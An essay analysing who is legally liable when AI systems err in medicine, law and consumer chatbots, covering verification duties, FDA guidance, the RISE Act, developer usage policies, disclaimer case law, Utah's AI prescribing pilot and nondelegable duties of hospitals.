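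Xu illustrates this with an invented patient who is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL, a sign of poor kidney function. A hospital's language model recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day and cites a guideline that does not exist. The drug's prescribing information halves the dose for patients who meet at least two of three criteria, which are being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL, and this patient meets all three. The busy doctor approves the dose, and the patient bleeds badly enough to need intensive care.

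The doctor in this example could have found the error quickly by opening the prescribing information, because the three criteria are simple and all the facts are in the record, so the example doesn't show an error that no professional could see. She missed it because she lacked time and the invented guideline made checking seem unnecessary. Xu's remedy fits that explanation better than the broader claim does. It would shift part of the liability to the developer if the output contained an error that could do serious harm, the model had backed it with fabricated evidence, and checking was not feasible in practice. Xu would also consider how people use a tool. In another invented case, clinicians accept 99% of a system's "low-risk" ratings, and Xu suggests reclassifying the system as autonomous even though a clinician is nominally in charge.

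Yao (2026) takes a middle position in *Acting with AI*, based on how professionals rely on human specialists. A doctor who follows a radiologist's reading, for example, has to "cross-examine" it by using her own judgment, catching obvious mistakes and asking about anything unclear. If the radiologist hid something important or presented a guess as a fact, liability can move back to the radiologist for negligent misrepresentation. Yao would treat AI developers similarly. The professional remains responsible for verifying the output if the system gives her adequate information about its uncertainty, sources and scope. If it doesn't, the developer loses the protection of her duty to verify. The injured party must still prove a lack of reasonable care, justified reliance and a resulting loss, in addition to a wrong output.

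Yao applies this to *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court that resembles the AI-drafted brief. Lawyers opposing a motion to dismiss filed opinions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. Yao considers two versions of the facts. If the interface presents the opinions as retrieved authorities, with no sources and no prompt to verify them, the developer may be liable. If it labels them as unverified text and displays an instruction to check a legal database, a lawyer who ignores this bears the main responsibility.

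Most real tools fall somewhere between these versions. A standing notice that the AI can make mistakes discloses uncertainty, but it applies equally to all thirty citations, so it doesn't help the lawyer decide which ones to check. To be useful, the information has to vary with the output. For instance, the tool might flag three citations that it could not find in a database. Any confidence scores have to be calibrated, so that about 90% of the answers marked 90% certain are right. Even with good flags, a lawyer may read the 27 unflagged cases less carefully, and the misused case is probably among them.

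Yao's proposal would at least reward openness, because courts could draw an adverse inference when the party that controlled the logs failed to keep them. Current law may not reward it. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault When AI Fails in Health Care* suggests that a poor but opaque model is less likely to attract a lawsuit than a better model that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque one caused the harm.

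### The FDA's independent-review criterion

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already considers whether a clinician can see the basis for a software recommendation, although it does so to decide what to regulate, not who should pay. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that it must be intended to let a health-care professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. If software meets all four, the professional's review in effect replaces the FDA's.

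The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, recommends how to satisfy this criterion. The developer should state the intended user and patients, and list the information the software needs. It should also explain in plain language how it built and validated the software, including which data it used and what clinical studies found, so that clinicians can judge whether the results apply to their patients. The output should identify relevant unknowns, such as missing or unexpected data. An insulin tool designed this way might display "no meal recorded since 1 p.m." beside the 20 units, which would probably help the clinician more than general documentation.

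The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the criterion. It reasons that the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review, and that urgency makes automation bias worse. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. The rule also depends on how urgent the task is, not on the clinician's workload. For example, a doctor with forty patients may have only seconds to consider an evening insulin dose, even though it is not an emergency.

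The insulin tool would probably remain a regulated device anyway, because another criterion for exemption excludes software that gives a specific treatment output or directive. The FDA says it will not enforce its device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate, but several insulin doses may be reasonable for the same patient. If the tool read a continuous glucose monitor, it would also be ineligible because the FDA counts those readings as a pattern rather than ordinary medical information.

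Xu argues that large language models cannot satisfy the independent-review criterion, for three reasons. First, an output is actually based on probability calculations that no clinician can inspect, and any explanation the model gives is just another output. Second, the sources it cites may be invented or may not support the claim. Third, a single confident recommendation does not show how uncertain the model was.

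The objection about sources is serious, and a developer can meet it only by making the sources quick to open and check. The objection about probability calculations is weaker than it seems, because a doctor can check a recommended apixaban dose against the prescribing information without knowing how the model arrived at it, just as a lawyer can look up a case without knowing why the model cited it. Not knowing how the model reached its output matters much more when there is no outside standard to check it against. If a tool predicts from two hundred variables that a patient will deteriorate next month, the doctor has nothing to compare the prediction with, and knowing the inputs won't tell her whether it is right.

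The criterion is also limited because it depends on what the developer intends the software to do. A developer can provide an excellent explanation that nobody reads. The guidance says developers may need to run usability tests in some cases, but it sets no minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch.

FDA regulation doesn't necessarily help a patient who sues, either. In *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, Tschider (2025) argues that FDA review is becoming less rigorous and that the agency lacks AI expertise. She warns that courts may still rely on the agency's process and the doctor's expertise, and so deny compensation to patients whom neither protected.

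### The RISE Act of 2025

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in the US Senate on 12 June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. This goes well beyond the learned intermediary doctrine, which covers only warnings. A patient would lose even a good claim that the insulin tool's design was defective. The bill defines an error partly as a false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so the immunity covers mistakes for which negligence law would normally hold the developer responsible. The bill would also override state law, under which most such claims arise, except for claims of fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

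In return, the developer has to publish a model card before deployment. This technical document covers the training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards against errors. It must be at least as rigorous as the cards of industry peers. The requirement sets no standard for the product itself, so a developer could disclose a high error rate and remain immune.

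The developer must also publish the model specification, the instructions that shape the model's behaviour for all users. These include the system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), any constitution or similar document used in training, and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers. The developer may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justifies each redaction in writing. A hospital might usefully learn from the specification that the developer instructed the tool always to name a single dose, but the doctor could not learn from it why tonight's dose is 20 units.

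The third requirement is that developers give professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of the system's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses. This is the closest equivalent of a drug label, and the most useful of the three requirements to a doctor or lawyer. But it covers only what the developer knows, so a developer that tested less would have less to disclose. California's strict liability for drugs also covers what the manufacturer could have found out.

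The immunity does not cover reckless or wilful misconduct, which limits that temptation. A developer that learned of overdoses and kept selling the tool unchanged would probably lose the immunity, while one that carelessly forgot to test the tool on patients with weak kidneys would probably keep it.

The update duty has gaps. A developer has 30 days to revise its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. Under the bill's update clause, a developer that misses the deadline loses the shield only if the lapse also causes harm after the deadline, although a patient might argue that the separate duty to maintain the documents "continuously" is stricter. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* leaves out the harm condition and reports that missing the deadline is enough. The shield could therefore block a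 claim by a patient injured on day 12 by a fault that the developer found on day 1. A developer that released a new version every four weeks could apparently keep its documents one version behind indefinitely. The deadline also arguably doesn't apply to failure-mode documentation, because the clause refers to documentation described in subsection (a)(1) and failure modes are covered in (a)(2).

Lummis's press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), says the bill clarifies that professionals "retain the legal duty" to exercise due diligence and verify the system's outputs. No operative clause in the bill imposes such a duty. The closest provision is a finding that professionals have obligations to understand their tools' capabilities and limitations, but a finding isn't binding. The press release's statement is defensible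 if "retain" means only that the bill leaves existing malpractice law and professional rules unchanged. But a doctor can comply with those rules and still miss an error in the system's output. If the developer was merely careless, the patient would then have no claim against the doctor or the developer, though he might have one against the hospital.

The bill defines a learned professional as someone with specialised training and a licence who is bound by professional standards and "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools", including AI products. Does the developer keep its immunity if a doctor accepts the 20 units without reading the screen?

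A patient's lawyer would argue that the immunity never applied, because the doctor exercised no independent judgment that evening and so was not a learned professional as the bill defines one. This reading keeps the phrase about independent judgment from being redundant, since the definition already requires a licence and professional standards. It would also give developers a strong reason to build tools whose output doctors check.

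The developer would reply that the definition describes a kind of person, not her conduct on one evening. Training, a licence and professional duties are all lasting characteristics, and the definition lists independent judgment alongside them. The bill's findings also state that unclear liability impedes the use of AI, and immunity would be very unclear if it depended on each doctor's attention. The developer's reading seems likelier, but the text doesn't settle the matter. Congress could settle it by stating in the immunity clause whether the professional must have reviewed the output.

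No court is likely to decide the point soon. As of 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the RISE Act as introduced, with no companion bill in the House. The bill's effective date, 1 December 2025, has passed, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it is enacted first. Steptoe lists two other bills at the same stage. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal claim against developers and deploying firms for harm that their systems cause. The Right to Override Act would protect health-care professionals who overrule an AI output, a power to refuse that the RISE Act does not address.

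### Developers' own rules on professional review

Some developers already require professional review as a condition of use. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an automated tracker. Its review requirement applies to high-risk recommendations in fields such as law and medicine, and expressly covers drug doses. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" each recommendation before anyone relies on it, must have authority to change it, and remains responsible for its accuracy. The person who receives the advice must also be told that AI helped produce it. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* had limited such requirements to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses, so a hospital tool that only doctors see was arguably exempt until the current policy took effect.

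The policy covers the brief less clearly, because it exempts internal drafting and research that is not the advice delivered. This matters little in practice, since the lawyer who signs the brief is a qualified reviewer anyway.

OpenAI's terms are looser. They ban tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. A doctor who glanced at the dose might count as appropriately involved.

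On paper, Anthropic's policy satisfies two of the five conditions, the reviewer's knowledge and her power to refuse. It sets no minimum time for the review and does not itself describe how the model fails, so a great deal depends on how "meaningfully" is interpreted. Anthropic can suspend a customer that breaks the rule, but it would struggle to tell from its own servers whether a doctor had thought about a dose or merely clicked to approve it. The policy is stricter where a model directly controls equipment such as an insulin pump. The equipment must then enforce its own limits, including dose limits, whatever the model outputs, which protects the patient even if nobody is paying attention.

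Terms like these may also affect lawsuits by people who never agreed to them. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, as Hogan Lovells recounts, the licence for a heart-disease prevention program left a clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The court held that the developer therefore owed no duty of care in negligence on those matters. Read broadly, the ruling would let a developer obtain by contract a protection that drug companies get only by giving an adequate warning. A more attractive, narrower reading is that the clause protected the developer because the clinic had accepted a task it could perform, since clinicians interpret scans and make diagnoses as part of their ordinary work. That reading would not extend to a clause that made a doctor responsible for finding the extra two units of insulin, because she could not find them.

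## Deciding what can be asked of the end user

When no professional stands between a chatbot and the public, developers usually ask users to check its answers. In 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each displayed a warning near the text box that the system can make mistakes and that people should check what it says.

A notice like this can help a developer in court. A judge may decide that the user had no good reason to believe the answer, so the claim fails. Or the judge may hold the developer liable but reduce the damages because the user was partly to blame.

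### Whether the user was entitled to believe the answer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same site that gave the correct rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week, but Air Canada refused.

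Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal, which rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, so it mattered whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers "should have to double-check information" from one part of its website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

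The correct answer was one click away, and checking is rarely easier than that. Rivers still did not require Moffatt to check, because Moffatt had no way of knowing that the page was more reliable than the chatbot. However, the decision doesn't mention any notice that the chatbot might be wrong. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms without producing them, so the case doesn't establish what effect a well-drafted disclaimer would have had.

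Warnings did count in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) recounts that Riehl already knew about the lawsuit, knew that ChatGPT was unreliable, and established within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

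Walters lost on every ground. According to the order, quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a reasonable user with Riehl's experience, who had seen the repeated warnings, would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". Walters also had no evidence that OpenAI had been less careful than a reasonable publisher, and he admitted that he had suffered no damage. Goldman considers the case too weak to teach much, but he points out that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is no point in bringing one. He also notes that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it.

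The two seemingly conflicting rulings involved different facts. Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money, whereas Riehl did not believe it and nobody lost anything. Riehl, not Walters, was also the one who saw the warnings. The Walters ruling therefore leaves open what happens when a user reads the notice, believes a false answer anyway and acts on it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks that English courts may also ask what a reasonable user would have understood, and that clear disclosures could matter a good deal. But unlike Riehl, the woman who takes lithium is not a journalist who has caught the system inventing things before, so a court that asked what a reasonable user in her position would believe might well reach a different answer.

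What can be asked of the user also depends on the subject of the answer. Air Canada could easily have checked what its chatbot said about the airline's own rules, but OpenAI can't check what its chatbot writes about every lawsuit in the country. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, made a related distinction in a non-binding statement on how English law treats harm from AI. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, a firm may have to answer for a chatbot's false statements if it presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf, or if it expressly or implicitly represents that the output is accurate. They advise firms to tell users that the output may be wrong.

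That advice probably helps, but a firm can't both invite customers to rely on a chatbot and disown whatever it tells them. *Chatbots duty of care*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, argues that if a company markets an "intelligent assistant", its duty may extend to the service a human assistant would give. On that view, what the company owes doesn't depend only on its terms and warnings. Some countries also restrict such terms by statute. In Singapore, a business can exclude liability for damage caused by its own negligence only if the term is reasonable, and Singapore Law Watch's *Chatbot glitches* suggests that a standard disclaimer for AI errors would probably fail that test.

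### Suits over advice

Courts have not settled how far these principles protect someone who follows a chatbot's wrong medical advice. In *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Marketplace asked Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, whether the company behind Doctronic, Utah's prescription-renewal system, would be responsible for the system's mistakes as a doctor would. She replied in June that the courts had not worked that out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

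The suits that Etkin and Joralemon list concern other kinds of harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the court ruled in May 2025 that a chatbot can be a product in a design-defect claim, whatever the company's terms of service disclaim. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeal court could review the ruling. OpenAI has faced similar product claims since August 2025, beginning with a wrongful-death suit in San Francisco. Kentucky's attorney general came closer to the question of advice in January 2026 by suing Character Technologies, alleging among other things that some of its chatbots described themselves to minors as licensed mental-health professionals.

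If other American courts follow *Garcia*, the woman with the lithium could argue that the chatbot's design was defective and would not have to show that she was right to trust it. In England she would probably have to prove negligence. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that strict product liability covers tangible goods, which leaves out most chatbots.

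### When the user is partly to blame

If she did prove negligence, the developer could argue that she contributed to her own injury. English courts can then reduce her damages according to how much she was at fault and how much her fault contributed to the harm. If her losses came to £10,000 and the judge thought her a quarter responsible, she would receive £7,500. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that contributory negligence "can reduce but not extinguish liability". A developer that failed to take reasonable care would therefore still pay some damages, however prominent its notice was.

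Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's main example. An AI system suggests a route across soft, tidal sands. The driver, who isn't using the system for business, knows of the likely hazard but crosses anyway, and the car gets stuck. The taskforce thinks a court should reduce what the driver can claim for the cost of recovering the car.

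This seems right, because the driver already knew the fact that made the output dangerous. The case would be different for a visitor who had never heard of the beach. But the taskforce introduces the example with a broader principle, that damages should be reduced where an AI error would obviously have serious consequences. Everyone knows that a mistake about medicines can be serious, so the woman taking lithium might lose part of her damages under that principle. She would lose nothing if the test were prior knowledge, as in the example, because she did not know that ibuprofen was a hazard.

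The narrower reading is fairer to her, although she knows that she takes a powerful drug and there is a pharmacist ten minutes away. Mills & Reeve add that courts are less likely to find fault with people who use AI outside business. The notice might count against her, because the taskforce also mentions users who ignore an AI system's instructions and warnings. But if a standing notice to check everything counted as such a warning, nearly every consumer would be at fault nearly all the time.

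### An opening time and a drug interaction

Suppose the same woman asks the chatbot when the pharmacy closes. She can check the answer on the pharmacy's website in a minute and will understand what she finds there. If she doesn't check and the answer is wrong, she finds the pharmacy closed and has wasted a walk. It's reasonable to leave this check to her.

The answer about ibuprofen differs at each step. Her lithium leaflet may refer to "non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs", in which case she has to know that ibuprofen is one. If she takes the tablets, the lithium in her blood may build up over days, and she may attribute the resulting nausea or tremor to something else.

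Etkin and Joralemon cite an experiment in which lay participants could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers, and trusted the two about equally. They also describe a test in which ChatGPT found no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, although the combination can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. That test dates from 2024 or earlier and current models do better, but a better model doesn't improve people's ability to judge an answer by reading it. Many people act on what they read. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those, roughly 7% of everyone surveyed, had changed their medicines because of it, though some of the changes may have been for the better.

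A developer could give the woman a reason to seek a second opinion by having the chatbot recommend asking a pharmacist whenever somebody asks about combining a prescription drug with another medicine. The system would have to recognise this type of question, but not answer it correctly. Some people would go to the pharmacy unnecessarily, and if the recommendation appeared too often, users would learn to ignore it. Still, she could follow it, whereas she cannot follow a general instruction to check important information.

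### Asking doctors to screen for chatbot advice

Etkin and Joralemon predict that some of the burden will fall on doctors who never saw the chatbot's answer. About one American adult in three now consults a chatbot about health in a given year. Under ordinary malpractice law, they argue, a prudent doctor can therefore foresee that patients will arrive with chatbot advice, and failing to ask about it "may start to look" like substandard care. No court has held this.

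Part of the duty already exists. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires clinicians to ask about everything a patient takes, including over-the-counter medicines. If the woman has begun taking ibuprofen, the clinician should learn of it by asking, wherever she got the idea. But the question could easily miss a drug she is only thinking of taking, or a diagnosis she has settled on after talking to a chatbot. Etkin and Joralemon would therefore add a short question about AI advice at intake and have doctors record why they accepted or rejected that advice.

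Patients may not volunteer that they have used AI. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 29% said that no patient had ever told them about using it. Research on herbal and similar remedies found that patients disclosed using them only about a third of the time. When they didn't, it was often because nobody had asked.

Asking takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but it comes too late for many errors. The woman hurts her back on a Saturday, takes the ibuprofen that evening and doesn't see her doctor for another three months. It would have helped her more if her doctor had told her, when first prescribing lithium, to ask before taking any painkiller.

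### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which doctors' involvement decreases in stages. Nolla Health's app lets an AI system write a patient's first prescription for acne, whereas Doctronic's only renews existing prescriptions. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan 10 to 15 minutes later. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the app prescribes only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

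ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's plan. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For patients 101 to 500, the system prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with any case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates.

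The table shows what doctors would have seen after 1,000 patients, assuming one prescription each and leaving out the extra reviews for side effects and escalations.

| Patients | Seen before treatment | Seen only afterwards | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 101–500 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 501–1,000 | 0 | 50 | 450 |
| Total | 100 (10%) | 450 (45%) | 450 (45%) |

A doctor would have seen 10% of the decisions in time to stop them. That share would fall to 2% by the 5,000th patient, and it was already zero for patients who joined after the first hundred.

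Before each move to the next stage, the company must show 95% agreement with the doctors and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The first two stages together last at least 12 weeks, so the third can't begin before late December 2026. These requirements are sensible for a low-risk condition, but they have weaknesses. The agreement figure allows five disagreements in every hundred cases, whatever they were about. It may also overstate how well the system performs if the doctors see its prescription before forming their own view. And if none of the first 500 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, by the same rule of thumb as before.

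Nolla's patients must supply facts that only they know, such as their medical history, which they can do far better than they can judge a prescription. Nolla can't use its terms for users to make them bear the loss, because under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), those terms may not "disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. But an injured patient would still need a legal claim that fits the case, and after the first hundred patients there is no prescribing doctor whose judgment a court could compare with that of a reasonable colleague.

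## Finding the duties a deploying firm cannot pass to its supplier

A hospital that buys an insulin tool can have the developer do much of the work, such as testing updates and looking for errors. But if the hospital's duty to its patient is nondelegable, it is still liable to the patient when the developer does that work carelessly. The hospital may recover the money from the developer later, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that.

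The word "nondelegable" is misleading, because the hospital may delegate the task but not the liability. It can also have the developer agree to cover any claims. Lord Blackburn explained the principle in 1881, in a passage the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013).

### Vicarious liability and personal duties

*Woodland* is the leading English case. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Basildon and suffered a serious brain injury. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard did not work for the council responsible for her school but came from an outside business, Direct Swimming Services. The lower courts struck out her argument that the council owed her a nondelegable duty. The Supreme Court restored it, so the council would be liable if she could prove that the teacher or the lifeguard had been negligent.

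Lady Hale imagined three girls hurt through somebody's carelessness in school swimming lessons. Amelia's private school has a contract to look after her. Belinda's school employs its own swimming staff and is vicariously liable for them. Clara's school has hired an outside business for the lessons, so she can recover from the school only if its duty is nondelegable. Hale thought ordinary people would be puzzled if Clara alone got nothing.

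Belinda's school is liable for its employee's wrong, while Clara's school is liable for breaching its own duty to ensure that whoever taught her took care.

A personal duty is stricter than either. If a court rule required the lawyer who signs a brief to read every cited case herself, she would breach it by having a colleague read them, even if the colleague did it well. Judges often call nondelegable duties "personal" too, but they mean only that the duty remains the defendant's.

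### Car brakes and an emergency room

American courts often start from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's earlier summary of tort law, which lists situations where hiring a contractor is no defence. Section 423 covers activities that threaten serious injury or death unless the equipment is carefully maintained. Section 424 covers safeguards required by statute or regulation. Other sections cover unusually risky work (section 416), landowners' duties to keep property safe (section 422) and businesses operating under a public franchise (section 428).

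Section 423 fits an insulin tool fairly well, since a badly maintained one could kill a patient. Section 424 would fit if a regulation required hospitals to double-check insulin doses and a hospital paid the developer to provide that check.

In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the California Supreme Court applied both sections to a car's brakes. Ramona Rath's brakes failed, and she hit Kathleen Maloney, who had stopped at a traffic light. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes three months earlier and installed a hose so that it rubbed against a wheel. Only a mechanic would have noticed, so Rath had not been negligent. Chief Justice Traynor still held her liable for the mechanic's negligence, because she benefited from the car and chose the mechanic. She could also insist on a mechanic who was able to pay a claim, and she could demand indemnity from him. Traynor considered the cost of insuring against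 accidents a proper cost of her driving.

Traynor refused to make drivers strictly liable for brake failures. A nondelegable duty ensures that someone with money pays for negligence, but it does not create liability when no one was negligent.

The Alaska Supreme Court extended the American doctrine to hospitals in *Jackson v. Power* (1987). Brett Jackson, aged 16, was flown to Fairbanks Memorial Hospital after falling from a cliff. The emergency doctor did not order tests that could have revealed damage to the blood vessels supplying his kidneys. Staff discovered the damage nine or ten hours after he arrived, and he lost both kidneys. The hospital argued that it was not responsible for any malpractice because the doctor worked for a separate company.

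The court disagreed. State regulations required the hospital to have a doctor available for emergencies, and its accreditation standards and own bylaws required more. The hospital could find the doctor however it liked, but it would be liable if he was negligent. The ruling did not cover patients whose own doctor treats them in the emergency room.

A later Alaska Supreme Court opinion described Alaska as the only state with this duty. Courts elsewhere relied on apparent agency, under which a hospital is liable if it lets patients believe an outside doctor works for it. Washington's highest court has since found a similar duty in the state's statutes and regulations, according to the Professional Negligence Law Reporter's *Hospital rendering emergency services has nondelegable duty regarding provision of those services* (2024).

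Legislators can undo such a duty. Halford's *Sponsor Statement* (1992) cited *Jackson* in introducing an Alaskan bill on hospitals' liability for non-employees. The Alaska Statutes' *Civil liability of hospitals for certain physicians* (2019) exempts a hospital from liability for an independent emergency doctor if the hospital posts a notice at least two feet square in every admitting area and publishes it in a newspaper each year, and if the doctor carries at least $500,000 of insurance per incident. A boy arriving by helicopter is unlikely to read the notice, so the insurance requirement probably protects him more. The exemption covers only physicians, so an Alaskan hospital could not use it to avoid liability for an AI tool.

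### The five features of *Woodland* and the insulin tool

Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment in *Woodland*, set aside cases about highways and unusually hazardous work. He found five features in the rest:

1. The injured person is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant for protection. A patient is one of Sumption's own examples.
2. An existing relationship puts him in the defendant's care and gives the defendant a positive duty to protect him. The hospital took on that duty when it admitted him.
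3. He has no control over how the defendant performs the duty. The patient did not choose the insulin tool and may not know that it exists.
4. The defendant has delegated a function that is integral to its duty, together with the care and control of the person that go with it. Choosing the dose is integral to treating him, but the hospital may not have delegated it to the developer, because a doctor still makes the decision and the developer never takes charge of the patient.
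5. The third party was negligent in performing that function. A developer that released the update suggesting 22 units instead of 20 without testing it on patients with weak kidneys would probably qualify.

A hospital patient easily satisfies the first three features, but they exclude many other users of AI. An ordinary client is not in a law firm's care in this sense, so the doctrine gives little help to the client whose lawyer files the AI-drafted brief. He has a contract instead, and Sumption noted that a firm contracting to do work normally promises that whoever does it will take care. The woman who asks a public chatbot about ibuprofen is vulnerable, but the developer has not taken her into its care.

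A hospital's own duty has limits too. In *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust*, which Sumption later approved, the court held that a hospital was not liable for an independent laboratory's analysis of a sample because the hospital was not treating the patient. A hospital that ran its insulin tool for patients at a neighbouring clinic might avoid liability for the same reason.

### When the developer was careful too

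Suppose the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously after a wrong dose. If the doctor was careless in accepting the dose, the hospital is vicariously liable for her negligence. If the hospital bought the tool without finding out whether it worked on patients like his, the hospital itself was negligent. The nondelegable duty matters when the doctor and the hospital took reasonable care but the developer did not.

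The hard case is when the developer also took reasonable care: it tested the tool properly, but the tool failed in a way no sensible engineer would have predicted. The AI system cannot be negligent either, because it is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty. On a literal reading of Sumption's fifth feature, the patient's claim therefore fails.

California law has the same limit. In a companion case to *Maloney*, the California Supreme Court (1968) considered another brake failure, in which a hydraulic line had burst where somebody had soldered it. An expert called the soldering "very amateurish", but nobody knew who had done it or when. The court let the car's owner try to prove that the defect was there before he bought the car and that a reasonable inspection would not have found it. If he proved both, he would have breached no duty, because neither he nor his mechanics would have been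 negligent.

Someone had evidently soldered that line badly, but they had repaired the car for an earlier owner and so were not performing the new owner's duty. This creates a second difficulty for the patient, even if the developer was careless. A developer that maintains the insulin tool under contract resembles Rath's mechanic, but one that sold the hospital a finished product with a hidden fault looks more like the person who soldered the line.

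English law used to make a similar distinction for equipment at work. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a fragment of a badly made tool flew into a workman's eye. His employer had bought the tool from a reputable supplier, and the House of Lords held that the employer was not liable for the manufacturer's negligence. In 1969 Parliament reversed that rule for employees but not for patients.

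A hospital would therefore argue that it bought equipment and delegated nothing. That argument is stronger if its doctors really decide each dose. If they accept whatever dose the tool recommends, the tool in practice sets the doses, and the hospital will find it harder to deny that it delegated the decision.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's answer

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* on 7 July 2026. It concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because vicarious liability requires another person to have committed a wrong. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an AI system.

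The taskforce imagined an NHS trust (the public body that runs a group of hospitals) using a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. The trust could not escape liability to a patient by arguing that a defect in the tool was the developer's fault. According to Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, the taskforce reasoned that diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide. The same reasoning should cover insulin doses.

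This answers the equipment argument, at least in the taskforce's opinion, because it treats a tool's developer much as *Woodland* treated the swimming business. It is less clear whether it also covers cases where nobody was careless. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even after taking all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) says that the holder of a nondelegable duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

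Both descriptions sound like strict liability, but they concern only the trust's care, not the developer's. The council in *Woodland* could not have defended itself by showing that it had chosen the swimming business carefully either. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin's summary of the rule still includes the third party's negligence. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) treats cases where the clinician was careful but the output was wrong as an unsolved problem. The defendant will argue that there was no breach, and the patient may have to pursue the developer instead.

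Suing the developer may not help him much. A&O Shearman note that developers who have not been negligent are generally not liable to people they have no contract with. Strict product liability, which the taskforce says applies only to tangible goods, might cover an insulin pump with a built-in model but probably not a program on the hospital's computers. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing whether to extend the statute to software.

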